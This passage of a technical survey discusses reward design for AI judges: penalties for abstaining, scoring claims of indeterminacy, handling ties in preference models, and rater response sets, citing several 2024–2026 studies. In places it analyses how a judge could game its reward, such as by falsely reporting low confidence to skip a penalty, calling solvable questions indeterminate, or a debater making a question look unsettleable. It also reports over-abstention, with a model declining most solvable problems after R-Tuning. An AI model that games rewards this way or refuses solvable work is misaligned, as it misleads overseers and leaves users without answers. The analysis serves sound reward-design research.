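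On the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents to consult, training with the three-valued reward cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent of questions and raised its right answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. With the two-valued reward, the model answered more questions correctly (60.3 per cent), but it got 39.5 per cent wrong and almost never abstained.

Wei and colleagues then varied the score for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, the threshold for answering is (1 + *a*)/2. The shares of right answers below follow from the scores they report.

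| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Abstentions rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which already counts an abstention as zero. If a user valued an abstention at half a right answer, the policy trained with +0.5 would score higher, by about 51.6 points to 49.2. The right reward depends on what happens after the model abstains. An abstention is worth more if a person can then easily check the question than if the user is left without an answer.

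Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive a threshold of 0.5 for the +1/0/−1 reward. They object that it stays the same however hard the questions are, and propose a reward that varies with difficulty. For a judge with two options, the 0.5 threshold has the drawback described above, since abstaining can at best equal a guess. The policy of Wei and colleagues still abstained on 14.6 per cent of comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger. This behaviour may have carried over from open questions. It would lose little reward where the policy could only guess at random, because a coin toss between two options also earns zero on average.

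GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size a developer has chosen. Suppose that in a group of eight samples for one question, a judge gives the same answer four times and abstains four times. If the answer is wrong and L is 1, the rewards are −1 for answering and 0 for abstaining, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If L is 3, the rewards are −3 and 0, but the mean is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. If the answer is right, the advantages are +1 for answering and −1 for abstaining, whatever L is.

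Over many such questions, the two pushes balance when half of the answers are right. The judge then learns a threshold of about 0.5, even though the developer set L to 3 to get a threshold of 0.75. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. An algorithm that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the penalty's size. The expected values in the rest of this section ignore GRPO's rescaling.

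### Knowing when to abstain

A penalty gives a model a reason to be selective, but it does not supply the probability that an answer is right, which the model needs to decide whether to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own reward in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* The reward is 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ (tau) is the confidence threshold for answering. They stated the threshold in the prompt and trained Qwen3-14B to answer factual questions or abstain. None of the variations they tried in reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain.

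Terven and colleagues left the answering model alone and trained a separate "selector" to predict whether a given answer was correct, which made the selector in effect a judge. The system showed an answer only if the selector's probability was above the threshold. This did better than a baseline that used the original model's own probability, after calibration, that its answer was true. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. When they moved it to a second set of questions without recalibrating it, the system scored worse than one that always abstains. A judge that has learned when to abstain on one set of questions may therefore abstain poorly on another, even when the reward is sound.

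A model that reasons at length can also give up partway. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat abstention as an action available at every step, with its own reward between 0 and 1. The model should stop once its chance of ending with a right answer falls below that reward, which is Chow's rule applied repeatedly. They estimated this chance with a small network that reads the internal states of a model solving mathematics problems. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16 per cent of the time when it answered everything. When it gave up on 90 per cent of the problems, it was right on 64 per cent of the rest, against 34 per cent for the other methods tested. This saves effort, but the model gave up because it was likely to fail, and all of the problems it gave up on had answers.

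### "Indeterminate" as a claim that can be false

An abstention can earn the same reward on a hard theorem as on a borderline case of "tall", but a verdict of "indeterminate" should earn less on the theorem, because it is wrong there. The expected reward depends on q, the probability that the question is determinate, and r, the probability that the judge's best guess is right if it is.

On a hard question, a judge might have q = 0.95 and r = 0.55, meaning it is nearly sure that there is an answer but has only slightly better than even odds of picking it. A right answer or a correct claim of indeterminacy scores 1. A wrong answer, or any definite answer to an indeterminate question, scores −1. The developer still has to decide how much to penalize a false claim of indeterminacy.

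| Verdict | Determinate, guess right (0.5225) | Determinate, guess wrong (0.4275) | Indeterminate (0.05) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.045 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Indeterminate", free when false | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.05 |
| "Indeterminate", charged 1 when false | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.90 |

If a false claim of indeterminacy carries no penalty, "indeterminate" is the best verdict on a question that the judge believes is 95 per cent likely to have an answer, because that verdict scores 1 if the question is indeterminate and loses nothing otherwise. When the judge's evidence is evenly balanced, r is 0.5 and "indeterminate" beats a guess however small the chance that the question is indeterminate. Training would therefore teach the judge to call every such question indeterminate. With a penalty of 1 for a false claim, the expected score for "indeterminate"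 in the 95 per cent example falls to 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, and the best guess scores higher.

If the charge is F and the probability of indeterminacy is 1 − q, the claim has an expected score of (1 − q) − qF. It beats abstaining only if 1 − q is above F/(1 + F). This has the same form as the abstention threshold, so a charge of 1 requires the judge to be more than 50 per cent sure that there is no answer, and a charge of 3 requires more than 75 per cent. Too high a charge would deter judges from making good claims. If a judge is 90 per cent sure that it is indeterminate whether a man of 178 centimetres is tall, the claim's expected score is 0.8 at a charge of 1 and zero at a charge of 9.

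The judge should also keep the option of abstaining. With r = 0.55 and a penalty of 1, its best verdict is "indeterminate" when q is below 0.5, a guess when q is above about 0.91, and abstention in between. If the format does not allow abstention, a judge in that middle range has to choose the verdict with the smaller expected loss. At q = 0.6, the expected score is −0.34 for a guess and −0.20 for "indeterminate", so the judge does best to call the question indeterminate even though it thinks the question probably has an answer. Removing abstention to force judges to commit would therefore produce more false claims of indeterminacy.

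### When labellers mistake hard questions for indeterminate ones

The penalty works only if someone can tell when a claim is false. In training, this requires a label on each question, but labellers may write "indeterminate" when they have simply failed to find the answer.

Suppose they do this to half of the determinate questions in the example. The share labelled indeterminate rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, leaving 0.475 labelled determinate. With the penalty of 1 still in place, calling a question indeterminate averages 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05, the same as when false claims carried no penalty, and again beats abstaining. If the judge is equally good on both halves of the determinate questions, guessing now averages 0.475 × 0.10 − 0.525, or about −0.48. Even a judge that answered every remaining determinate question correctly would average only 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05, so it would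 learn to call questions indeterminate even when it could solve them.

A higher penalty only partly solves the problem. At a penalty of 1.2, the claim has an expected score of −0.045, slightly less than abstaining. But if labellers mislabel 80 per cent of the determinate questions, the share labelled indeterminate is 0.81, and the claim's expected score is 0.81 − 0.19 × 3 = 0.24 even at a penalty of 3. The penalty applies only to questions labelled determinate, so it cannot correct for determinate questions that were labelled indeterminate.

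The nearest real case is a reward variant that Wei and colleagues tested. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. On the marked questions, the policy received 1 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for anything else, including a right answer. Pan and colleagues note that every question in their version of this training set has an answer.

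With the three-valued reward on the other questions, this variant did slightly worse than the plain +1/0/−1 rule. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of right answers minus wrong ones was 23.2 points, compared with 25.6 for the plain rule. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from fewer right answers. Wei and colleagues think the labels went out of date because they stayed fixed while the policy's knowledge changed during training. Labels for determinacy could also go out of date if labellers mark open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis "indeterminate" and someone later solves them.

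The effect in that experiment is small, and "I don't know" was at least a true description of the policy at the time of marking. A method called R-Tuning, which trains the question-answering model to imitate the answer "I don't know" on the marked questions, without any reward, had a larger effect. Wei and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0 per cent of them, but after R-Tuning it solved 2.4 per cent and declined 91.3 per cent. The relabelling was not the only cause of the drop, because training on the ordinary answer key also cut the share solved, to 16.3 per cent, though that model kept attempting the problems.

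### Four ways to treat an item labelled indeterminate

Many judges report a probability instead of a verdict, and a question labelled indeterminate has no outcome to score it against. The developer can leave such questions out, give them a target of 0.5, add a third class, or accept more than one answer. From here on, r is the probability that the answer is "yes" given that the question is determinate.

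Leaving an item out, or *voiding* it, means that it earns no reward or penalty whatever the judge reports, as with a called-off bet or a forecasting question that a competition annuls because its wording turned out to be unclear. Under the Brier score, the judge's expected penalty for reporting p is then

q × [r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²].

The factor q changes the size of the penalty but not the best report, which is p = r, the trivalent probability that Égré and colleagues define. The chance that a question is indeterminate therefore gives a judge trained this way no incentive to hedge, but the judge also never learns to recognize indeterminate questions. It may keep reporting 0.9 for "he is tall" on borderline cases without any penalty.

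Voiding is also sensitive to mislabelling, though less obviously. If labellers void the questions they cannot solve, the judge gets feedback only on the easier ones. It may then be well calibrated on those but overconfident on the harder ones, and the training scores would not show this.

A target of 0.5 looks like a natural compromise between "yes" and "no". The expected penalty becomes

qr(1 − p)² + q(1 − r)p² + (1 − q)(0.5 − p)².

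A squared penalty is smallest when the report equals the average target. The target is 1 with probability qr, 0 with probability q(1 − r), and 0.5 with probability 1 − q, so the best report is

p = qr + (1 − q)/2.

Three judges can report 0.7 for different reasons. The first is certain that the question is determinate and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The second thinks the question is only half likely to be determinate but is 90 per cent sure of "yes" if it is, so it reports 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.7. The third gives the question a 40 per cent chance of being determinate and would be certain of "yes" in that case. Someone who sees only the 0.7 can't tell whether to look for more evidence or to ask what the question means.

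Training towards the 0.5 target also directly teaches a judge to hedge when the labels are poor. A judge with q = 0.95 and r = 0.9 should report 0.88. If labellers mark half of the determinate questions indeterminate, its best report falls to 0.475 × 0.9 + 0.525 × 0.5 = 0.69, even though its evidence about the answer is just as strong.

With a third class, the judge gives separate probabilities to "yes", "no" and "indeterminate", which add up to 1. Its best report is qr for "yes", q(1 − r) for "no" and 1 − q for "indeterminate". A three-class Brier score sums the squared gaps between these probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The two judges above would report (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.5), so a reader could tell them apart. The third class has to mean "indeterminate" and not "abstain", because a labeller can mark a question as having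 no determinate answer, but whether a judge should abstain depends on the judge.

The remaining option is to label the item with a set of acceptable answers and reward the judge for any of them. This suits a question with several good answers. For the pizza question, the set could contain "it depends on the total" and "five, if there were eight slices". The method works badly for a yes-or-no question that has no answer. If the set is "yes" and "no", every report puts all of its probability inside the set, so the judge gets the same score whatever it reports, which has the same effect as voiding the item. If the set also includes "indeterminate", a judge that picks a single verdict earns as much for "yes" as for "indeterminate", which is more accurate. If "indeterminate" is the only member, the label amounts to a third class.

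| Treatment | Best report if surely determinate, then 70% "yes" | Best report if 50% determinate, then 90% "yes" | What the report conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 0.7 | 0.9 | r only |
| Target of 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | A mixture of q and r |
| Third class | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.5 | Both |
| Set containing "yes" and "no" | 0.7 | 0.9 | r only |

Adding a third class is the only one of the four options that rewards a judge for recognizing that a yes-or-no question has no answer. Voiding is reasonable for a developer who wants good probabilities on determinate questions and has another way to identify indeterminate ones. The 0.5 target is the hardest to defend because it distorts the probabilities on determinate questions without identifying the indeterminate ones.

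### Asking for q and r separately

A judge can also report q and r as two numbers. The developer scores q on every item, against a label of 1 for determinate and 0 for indeterminate, and scores r only on the items labelled determinate. With the Brier score the total penalty is

(q − d)² + d(r − y)²,

where d is the determinacy label and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The two parts do not interfere, so the judge does best to report both numbers honestly. The judge in the second column of the table would report q = 0.5 and r = 0.9. If the answer turned out to be "yes", its penalty would be 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. If the item turned out to be indeterminate, the penalty would be 0.25, and the value of r would not matter.

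These two numbers, q and r, hold the same information as the probabilities of the three classes. With the logarithmic score, the rewards are also the same. When the answer is "yes", the three-class format gives a score of ln(qr), which equals ln q + ln r, the sum of the scores for q and r.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained reasoning models to answer a question and then state their confidence that the answer was correct. The reward combined a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the confidence, and it improved both accuracy and calibration. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but the same kind of reward could score a judge's second number, r. Because the models' confidence was only about correctness, q would need its own score.

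Whether r is scored must depend on the label, not on the judge's own report. Suppose a developer skips the score for r whenever the judge reports a q of 0.5 or less, treating that as a verdict of indeterminate. A judge whose actual estimates are 0.55 for both q and r could then report a q of 0.5. This would add 0.0025 to its expected penalty for q but remove an expected penalty of 0.136 for r. Training would therefore teach the judge to report a low q whenever it was unsure what the answer was.

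If a judge reports both numbers honestly, they can be turned into a verdict after training. With the scoring used earlier and a penalty of 1, a guess has an expected score of 2qr − 1. The judge should therefore answer if qr is above 0.5, claim indeterminacy if q is below 0.5, and otherwise abstain. For the two judges that both report 0.7 under the 0.5 target, qr is 0.7 and 0.45, so only the first should answer. A hospital and a quiz website could apply different penalties to the same numbers without retraining the judge.

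The method still needs labels for whether each question has a determinate answer, and an ordinary answer key does not contain them. These labels are sometimes easier to get than answers. In October 2026, a labeller could have marked the Riemann hypothesis determinate without knowing whether it was true. The developer could have scored q immediately and waited for a proof before scoring r. A question-writer who deletes the number of slices from a pizza problem knows that the new version is underspecified, and underspecified questions need their own label. There is no agreed label for the continuum hypothesis.

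Poor labels also damage a two-number report, but the damage is easier to find. If labellers mark half of the determinate questions indeterminate, the best report of q in the running example drops from 0.95 to 0.475. The best report of r stays at 0.55, provided the judge is equally good on both halves. A developer who suspects the labels can recheck a sample and correct only q. With a 0.5 target, the same mistake would have changed the judge's only number.

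## Ties and several acceptable answers in reward models and judges

The scoring rules above need a label for each question, but a reward model trained on pairs of answers usually has none. It learns only which answer a labeller preferred, not whether the question had a correct answer or whether the labeller saw any difference between the two answers.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

The usual method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then turns each score into a positive "strength", s = exp(r). The probability that a labeller prefers A is

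P(A) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B).

If the strengths are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.75. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Two very bad answers to one question can therefore score as high as two excellent answers to another.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. In the example, it is 0.29 if the labeller chose A and 1.39 if the labeller chose B. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the gap between the scores is equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

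The probabilities of A and B always add up to 1, so the formula can't assign any probability to a tie. The closest it can come is to give both answers equal scores and predict that labellers will choose each half the time. It makes the same prediction when half the labellers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

Arbitrary choices also affect training. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used dataset. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois both say that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each a quality score of 8.5, but the dataset records one as preferred and the other as rejected. Even if a reward model correctly scores them equally, training pushes it towards the "preferred" one with a gradient of 0.5. Over many such pairs, random choices would roughly cancel out. But if labellers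 break ties by habit, say by choosing the longer answer, the reward model learns to do the same.

### Adding a tie to the formula

In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the formula by requiring a clear lead for a win. Their version has a tie parameter, θ (theta), which is at least 1:

- P(A wins) = s_A ÷ (s_A + θs_B)
- P(B wins) = s_B ÷ (s_B + θs_A)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

When θ is 1, ties have zero probability and the formula is the same as Bradley and Terry's. The table compares the formula at θ = 2 with Bradley and Terry's.

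| Strengths of A and B | Bradley–Terry: A wins | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

A tie is most likely when the strengths are equal, and its probability is then (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). This makes it hard for a single θ to suit a whole dataset. Asked whether a man of 178 centimetres is tall, a good labeller might call "yes" and "no" a tie nine times out of ten, which would require a θ of 19. But an answer three times as strong as its rival would then win only 14 per cent of the time and tie 85 per cent of the time, even on an arithmetic question. A reward model could avoid this by predicting a separate θ for each question, as a second number much like the probability of determinacy in the previous section.

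Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when labellers see ties but have to choose anyway. If they toss a coin in the 3-to-1 example, A gets the 60 per cent of comparisons it wins outright plus half of the 26 per cent that are tied, or about 73 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices will infer a ratio of 2.7 instead of 3. With θ = 5, ties are more common and the inferred ratio falls to 1.9. The error always makes preferences look weaker but never reverses them, so the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. However, the weaker reward has less influence on the policy when a KL penalty favours the other answer.

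### Early experiments with ties

Both teams ran their tests in 2024 on models that are small and old by today's standards. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by the change in the policy's log-probability for it, so the formulas above apply directly.

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human labels for ties, so they asked two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553. Both labellers judged the same answers, so the fourfold difference reflects how strictly each interpreted "equally good". A fitted θ would likewise depend on both the labeller and the answers. The researchers then trained a policy with the Rao–Kupper formula and compared it with one trained by ordinary DPO. The tie-aware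 policy won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and won well over half the comparisons when every pair was a tie.

Guo and colleagues built the same formula into a method they also call TODO. When a pair is tied, the update lowers the higher score and raises the lower one, and it does nothing if the scores are equal. They varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size, so ties replaced clear preferences. On pairs that GPT-4 scored, going from no ties to 20 per cent lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy slightly with both methods, from 76.4 to 75.0 per cent with DPO and from 77.2 to 76.4 with TODO. On conversations that people judged, adding 17 per cent ties raised TODO's accuracy from 76.8 to 78.5 per cent and lowered DPO's from 77.5 to 76.3.

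These results are modest evidence that ties contain useful information. TODO often beat DPO even when the data contained no ties, so part of its advantage comes from requiring the preferred response to score clearly higher. TODO also can't be used as a tie detector, because Guo and colleagues fixed the parameter at a value equivalent to θ = 1.65. This gives a tie a probability of at most 0.24, so it is never the most likely of the three outcomes, however close the scores.

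A tie also has a limited effect on the policy. A tie between "he is tall" and "he is not tall", for example, trains it to favour neither answer. It doesn't train the policy to answer that the man is a borderline case, because that answer isn't in the pair. To reward that answer, a developer has to include it in the comparisons and have labellers prefer it to both definite answers.

### Four meanings of a tie

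Labellers and judges call a tie for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different training signal.

| Meaning | Example | What could break the tie | Suitable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | The two answers about Ninette de Valois | A clear improvement to either answer | Equal scores |
| Cannot tell | Two long proofs with opposite conclusions, which the judge cannot check | More evidence or computation | None until someone checks |
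| Not comparable | A blunt, precise reply and a kinder, vaguer one | Knowing what the user needs | Depends on the user |
| No fact | "He is tall" and "he is not tall" | Nothing | Both below "he is a borderline case" |

Two equally bad answers should also get equal scores, but a developer may want to know that they are bad. Liu, Ge and Zhu let models comparing finished answers choose "Both" or "Neither" as well as A or B, which separates two good answers from two useless ones. They then counted only the clear wins and losses.

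Slightly improving one of two replies helps to show whether they are equally good or not comparable. If they are equally good, adding a useful sentence to one should make it the better reply. If one is precise and the other kind, a slightly kinder version of the kind reply may still be neither better nor worse than the precise one. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. A single score can't represent such a case, because if the two replies start with equal scores, any improvement to one puts it ahead.

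Repeating a judgement can reveal that a judge cannot tell which answer is better. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) studies how inconsistent language-model judges are with themselves. A judge that picks A on one run and B on the next gives different evidence from one that calls a tie every time, but averaging removes the difference. Radharapu and colleagues, for example, count a tie as half a win when they convert verdicts into probabilities, so a win, a tie and a loss over three rounds average 0.5, the same as three ties.

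Researchers can make the same mistake when they look for ties in existing data. Liu, Ge and Zhu point to pairs of answers for which the average preference across ten reward models was close to zero, and suggest that many of these are ties. In one pair, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one answer lists several themes and the other rambles about homelessness. The average preference was zero, but the standard deviation across the models was 0.36. Because the models disagreed about which answer was better, the pair looks like a case of "cannot tell", and a careful reader might well prefer one answer.

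### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

The same problem arises when people rate one answer at a time. Raters who must say whether a comment is toxic may think that either rating is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced choice*, where the rater selects one option, with *response sets*, where the rater selects every reasonable option. With a response set, the possible replies to the toxicity question are "yes", "no", and "yes and no".

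Suppose 20 per cent of raters would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30 per cent would accept only "not toxic", and 50 per cent would accept either. If all of them have to choose one label, and four-fifths of those who accept either pick "toxic", 60 per cent of all raters will choose "toxic". A second comment could get the same result from 60 per cent who accept only "toxic" and 40 per cent who accept only "not toxic". The forced choices are identical, although nobody finds the second comment ambiguous.

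Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship as

O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* (unrelated to the tie parameter) is the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they considered the item carefully. E contains the rates at which raters mistakenly mark a different set. F describes how often raters with a given set choose each option when they must pick one, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. If a tenth of the undecided raters in the example overlook "toxic" and mark only "not toxic", the observed sets are 20, 35 and 45 per cent, and the forced choices fall to 56 per cent "toxic". A developer can't recover θ* from that 56 per cent alone, because many combinations of opinion, error and tie-breaking would produce it.

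This affects the choice of judge, because developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. Suppose a judge accepts the same ratings as the human raters and is undecided just as often, but labels four-fifths of its undecided cases "not toxic". It will call the first comment toxic 30 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the humans, and will look like a bad judge even though it accepts the same ratings as they do. Another judge could match the 60 per cent while accepting quite different ratings.

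To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues gave language models both kinds of instructions on tasks such as rating a summary's fluency or checking whether it matches its source, and sampled each model ten times per item. For fluency, they estimated how often a judge that had chosen the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges, so the judges broke ties very differently.

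*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* selected judges by standard agreement measures and tested how well those judges decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had a given property. The first version, which tested five models on one toxicity dataset, reported that standard validation could pick a judge 34 per cent worse than the alternative. The final version, which covered 11 tasks and nine models, put the figure at 31 per cent. Both figures are for the worst case, and in some tasks the standard measure picked the best judge.

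The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so in the 11-task experiments Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the rate at which people who chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one, over the range they had found in the models. The results therefore show how much damage forced choice could do if people broke ties in these ways, but not how people actually break ties. Finding out may take fairly little data. In the simulations, about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to estimate the tie-breaking pattern and choose judges almost as well as with complete information.

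Their simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and state exactly when raters should use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing the judge with the share of raters who accept each option.

### Disagreement as a source of labels

Response sets could also supply some of the labels that a third verdict requires. Suppose a hundred raters split evenly when they must choose between "yes" and "no". If all of them would have accepted either answer, the question may be borderline. If half would accept only "yes" and half only "no", the label is more likely to be "contested", provided the raters are informed and have reasons for their views.

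But a response set doesn't show why a rater accepted both options. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes ambiguity, where the instruction lacks context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Raters might mark two answers for both the pizza question and the tall man question, but a clarification would settle only the pizza question.

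Raters may also mark both options because they are stuck. Someone who can't follow a proof might consider "correct" and "incorrect" equally reasonable ratings. If the developer records that as indeterminacy, the mislabelled data will reward the judge for false claims of indeterminacy. The instructions should therefore distinguish "either rating would be right" from "I don't know which rating is right".

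Disagreement between raters has the same weakness. People disagree about whether 0.999… equals 1, although it does. Small samples also add noise. For some of their datasets, Radharapu and colleagues kept questions on which no more than 70 per cent of raters gave the same answer, in some cases with 25 raters per question. If 80 per cent of the population would give the same answer to a question, a random sample of 25 will still fall within that limit about one time in nine. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to label a question contested, let alone indeterminate.

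### Judges that could have called a tie

Radharapu and colleagues built a benchmark that shows how judges behave when a tie is available. It has about 900 questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, causation, ambiguous language, unsolved problems, matters of taste, public controversies and social norms. Four of the datasets include the distribution of human answers. For the other six, the researchers relied on how the questions were selected or on earlier classifications. For example, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions of taste, and the researchers checked that they were subjective.

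The five models judged in several ways. In pairwise judging, a model compared two short answers that another copy of the same model had written for opposite sides. In pointwise judging, it scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In debates, two copies argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner or called a tie.

The fall in neutrality mentioned earlier was largest when models compared two answers. On controversial questions, models were neutral 79 to 96 percentage points less often as pairwise judges than as answerers, and on matters of taste, 72 to 96 points less often. Debate reduced neutrality on controversial questions by 35 to 75 points. Pointwise scoring had a less consistent effect. On ambiguous language, it made four of the five models more neutral, including Claude 3.5 Haiku by 62 points.

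A fall in neutral verdicts doesn't necessarily mean that the judges took sides on the question. The answerers assessed a question, while the judges compared two pieces of writing for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. A judge can rate one essay as better argued while treating neither side of the controversy as right. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid close attention to reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the essays with one-word answers, GPT-4o became extremely neutral but also gave those answers very low scores, so the ties seem to mean that both answers were equally poor.

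If a judge regularly favours the essay on one side, the policy will learn to take that side, whatever the cause of the preference. In the debates, the judge affected the tie rate far more than the debaters did.

| Judge | Ties, averaged over all datasets (%), range across five debater models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8–11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20–27 |
| Mistral 7B | 32–38 |
| GPT-4o | 33–40 |
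| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–65 |

Changing the debaters moved the tie rate by at most seven points, but changing the judge could move it by more than 50. Even the two Llama models differ by about 40 points. The smaller one's high rate could reflect good judgement about open questions or an inability to tell strong arguments from weak ones, and the number of ties isn't enough to tell which. Current judges may have quite different rates, so it is worth measuring a judge's tie rate before using it for training, both on questions with answers and on questions without them.

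The benchmark has almost none of the first kind by design. Its treatment of unsolved problems is a weakness, because it counts neutrality as the desired verdict on questions such as whether parallel universes exist. An unsolved problem usually has an answer that nobody has found. A judge should say that the answer is unknown, and may reasonably prefer the side with better evidence. Rewarding neutrality on these questions would teach the judge to treat hard problems as matters of opinion. Unsolved problems also account for some of the largest falls in neutrality, of 78 to 92 points for the two commercial models and up to 95 for the others.

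Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions lack a consensus, for example whether Adam and Eve really existed. They also accept that developers sometimes want a model to take a position on a disputed matter, such as drinking laws, which differ between countries.

### Preferring an abstention to an attempted answer

A tie can make a policy indifferent between two definite answers, but the policy can learn to favour an abstention only if the training pairs contain one. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

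For each question, the researchers prepared six sets of legal passages. Three sets contained the passage needed to answer it and nine irrelevant ones, and the other three contained only irrelevant passages. Four language models answered every question from every set, and another model labelled the 2,400 responses. When the needed passage was missing, the researchers preferred an abstention to any attempted answer. When it was present, they preferred an attempted answer to an abstention, and compared two attempts first by how well the passages supported them, then by correctness and completeness.

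All of the questions have answers, so the pairs teach a reward model to favour abstention when the evidence is missing, but not to recognize indeterminacy. When the needed passage is present, even a wrong answer beats an abstention, because correctness counts under the legal rule only after whether the model tried to answer. A model that finds the right passage but can't interpret it would therefore do better to guess. The +1/0/−1 reward in the previous section instead ranks an abstention above a wrong answer.

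The researchers discarded ties, so they used only 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. When the needed passage was missing, two sensible abstentions counted as a tie, and so did two invented answers. The researchers could have trained on both kinds of tie with the Rao–Kupper formula, but the reward model would have learned only that the two responses in each pair deserve equal scores.

Before any fine-tuning, Franzone and colleagues tested 14 general models and several specialist reward models on an existing benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents. The models picked the preferred response only slightly more often than chance. Most favoured shorter responses, and did better on pairs testing conciseness than on pairs testing refusal or completeness. These judgments are a poor basis for rewarding abstention, but they aren't evidence that the models generally preferred an attempted answer.

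Length was a problem in the new data too. For the general models, the researchers scored a response by its probability. One version of this score adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. Each is negative, so longer responses tend to score lower. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −6.9, while twenty total −13.9. Preferred abstentions were often shorter than the invented answers, so a model could choose correctly by favouring the shorter response. The researchers therefore used the average log-probability per token on the legal benchmark. For training, they also rewrote abstentions and rejected answers to bring their length and structure closer to those of the preferred answers.

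Ministral 8B chose the preferred response in 59.3 per cent of legal test pairs before fine-tuning, 61.9 per cent after training on the original legal pairs, and 81.8 per cent after training on the rewritten, length-balanced pairs. Adding general pairs raised this to 84.9 per cent. Gemma 2 2B improved by a similar amount. The test set has only 156 pairs, and language models labelled them without checks by legal experts. Because the rewritten abstentions follow templates, the models may also have learned to recognize their wording.

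Two further tests of Ministral 8B covered American law. Before fine-tuning, it answered "yes" to almost all the yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, getting every "yes" question right but only 0.3 per cent of the "no" questions. After fine-tuning, it got 60.7 per cent of the "yes" questions and 74.2 per cent of the "no" questions right. On bar exam questions its accuracy rose from 56.4 to 60.7 per cent, which could be due to chance, and two Qwen models gained little on either test. Both tests require a definite answer, so they can't show whether the preference for abstention carries over to another legal system. Franzone and colleagues also leave open whether better choices between finished responses would lead a model to write better ones.

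## Debates that can end without a winner

A reward model scores answers that a policy has already written, but in a debate both sides write for the judge and earn reward by persuading it, so a rule about ties also affects what they argue. If a tie earns more reward than a loss, a losing debater can gain by making the question look impossible to settle.

### How debaters earn reward

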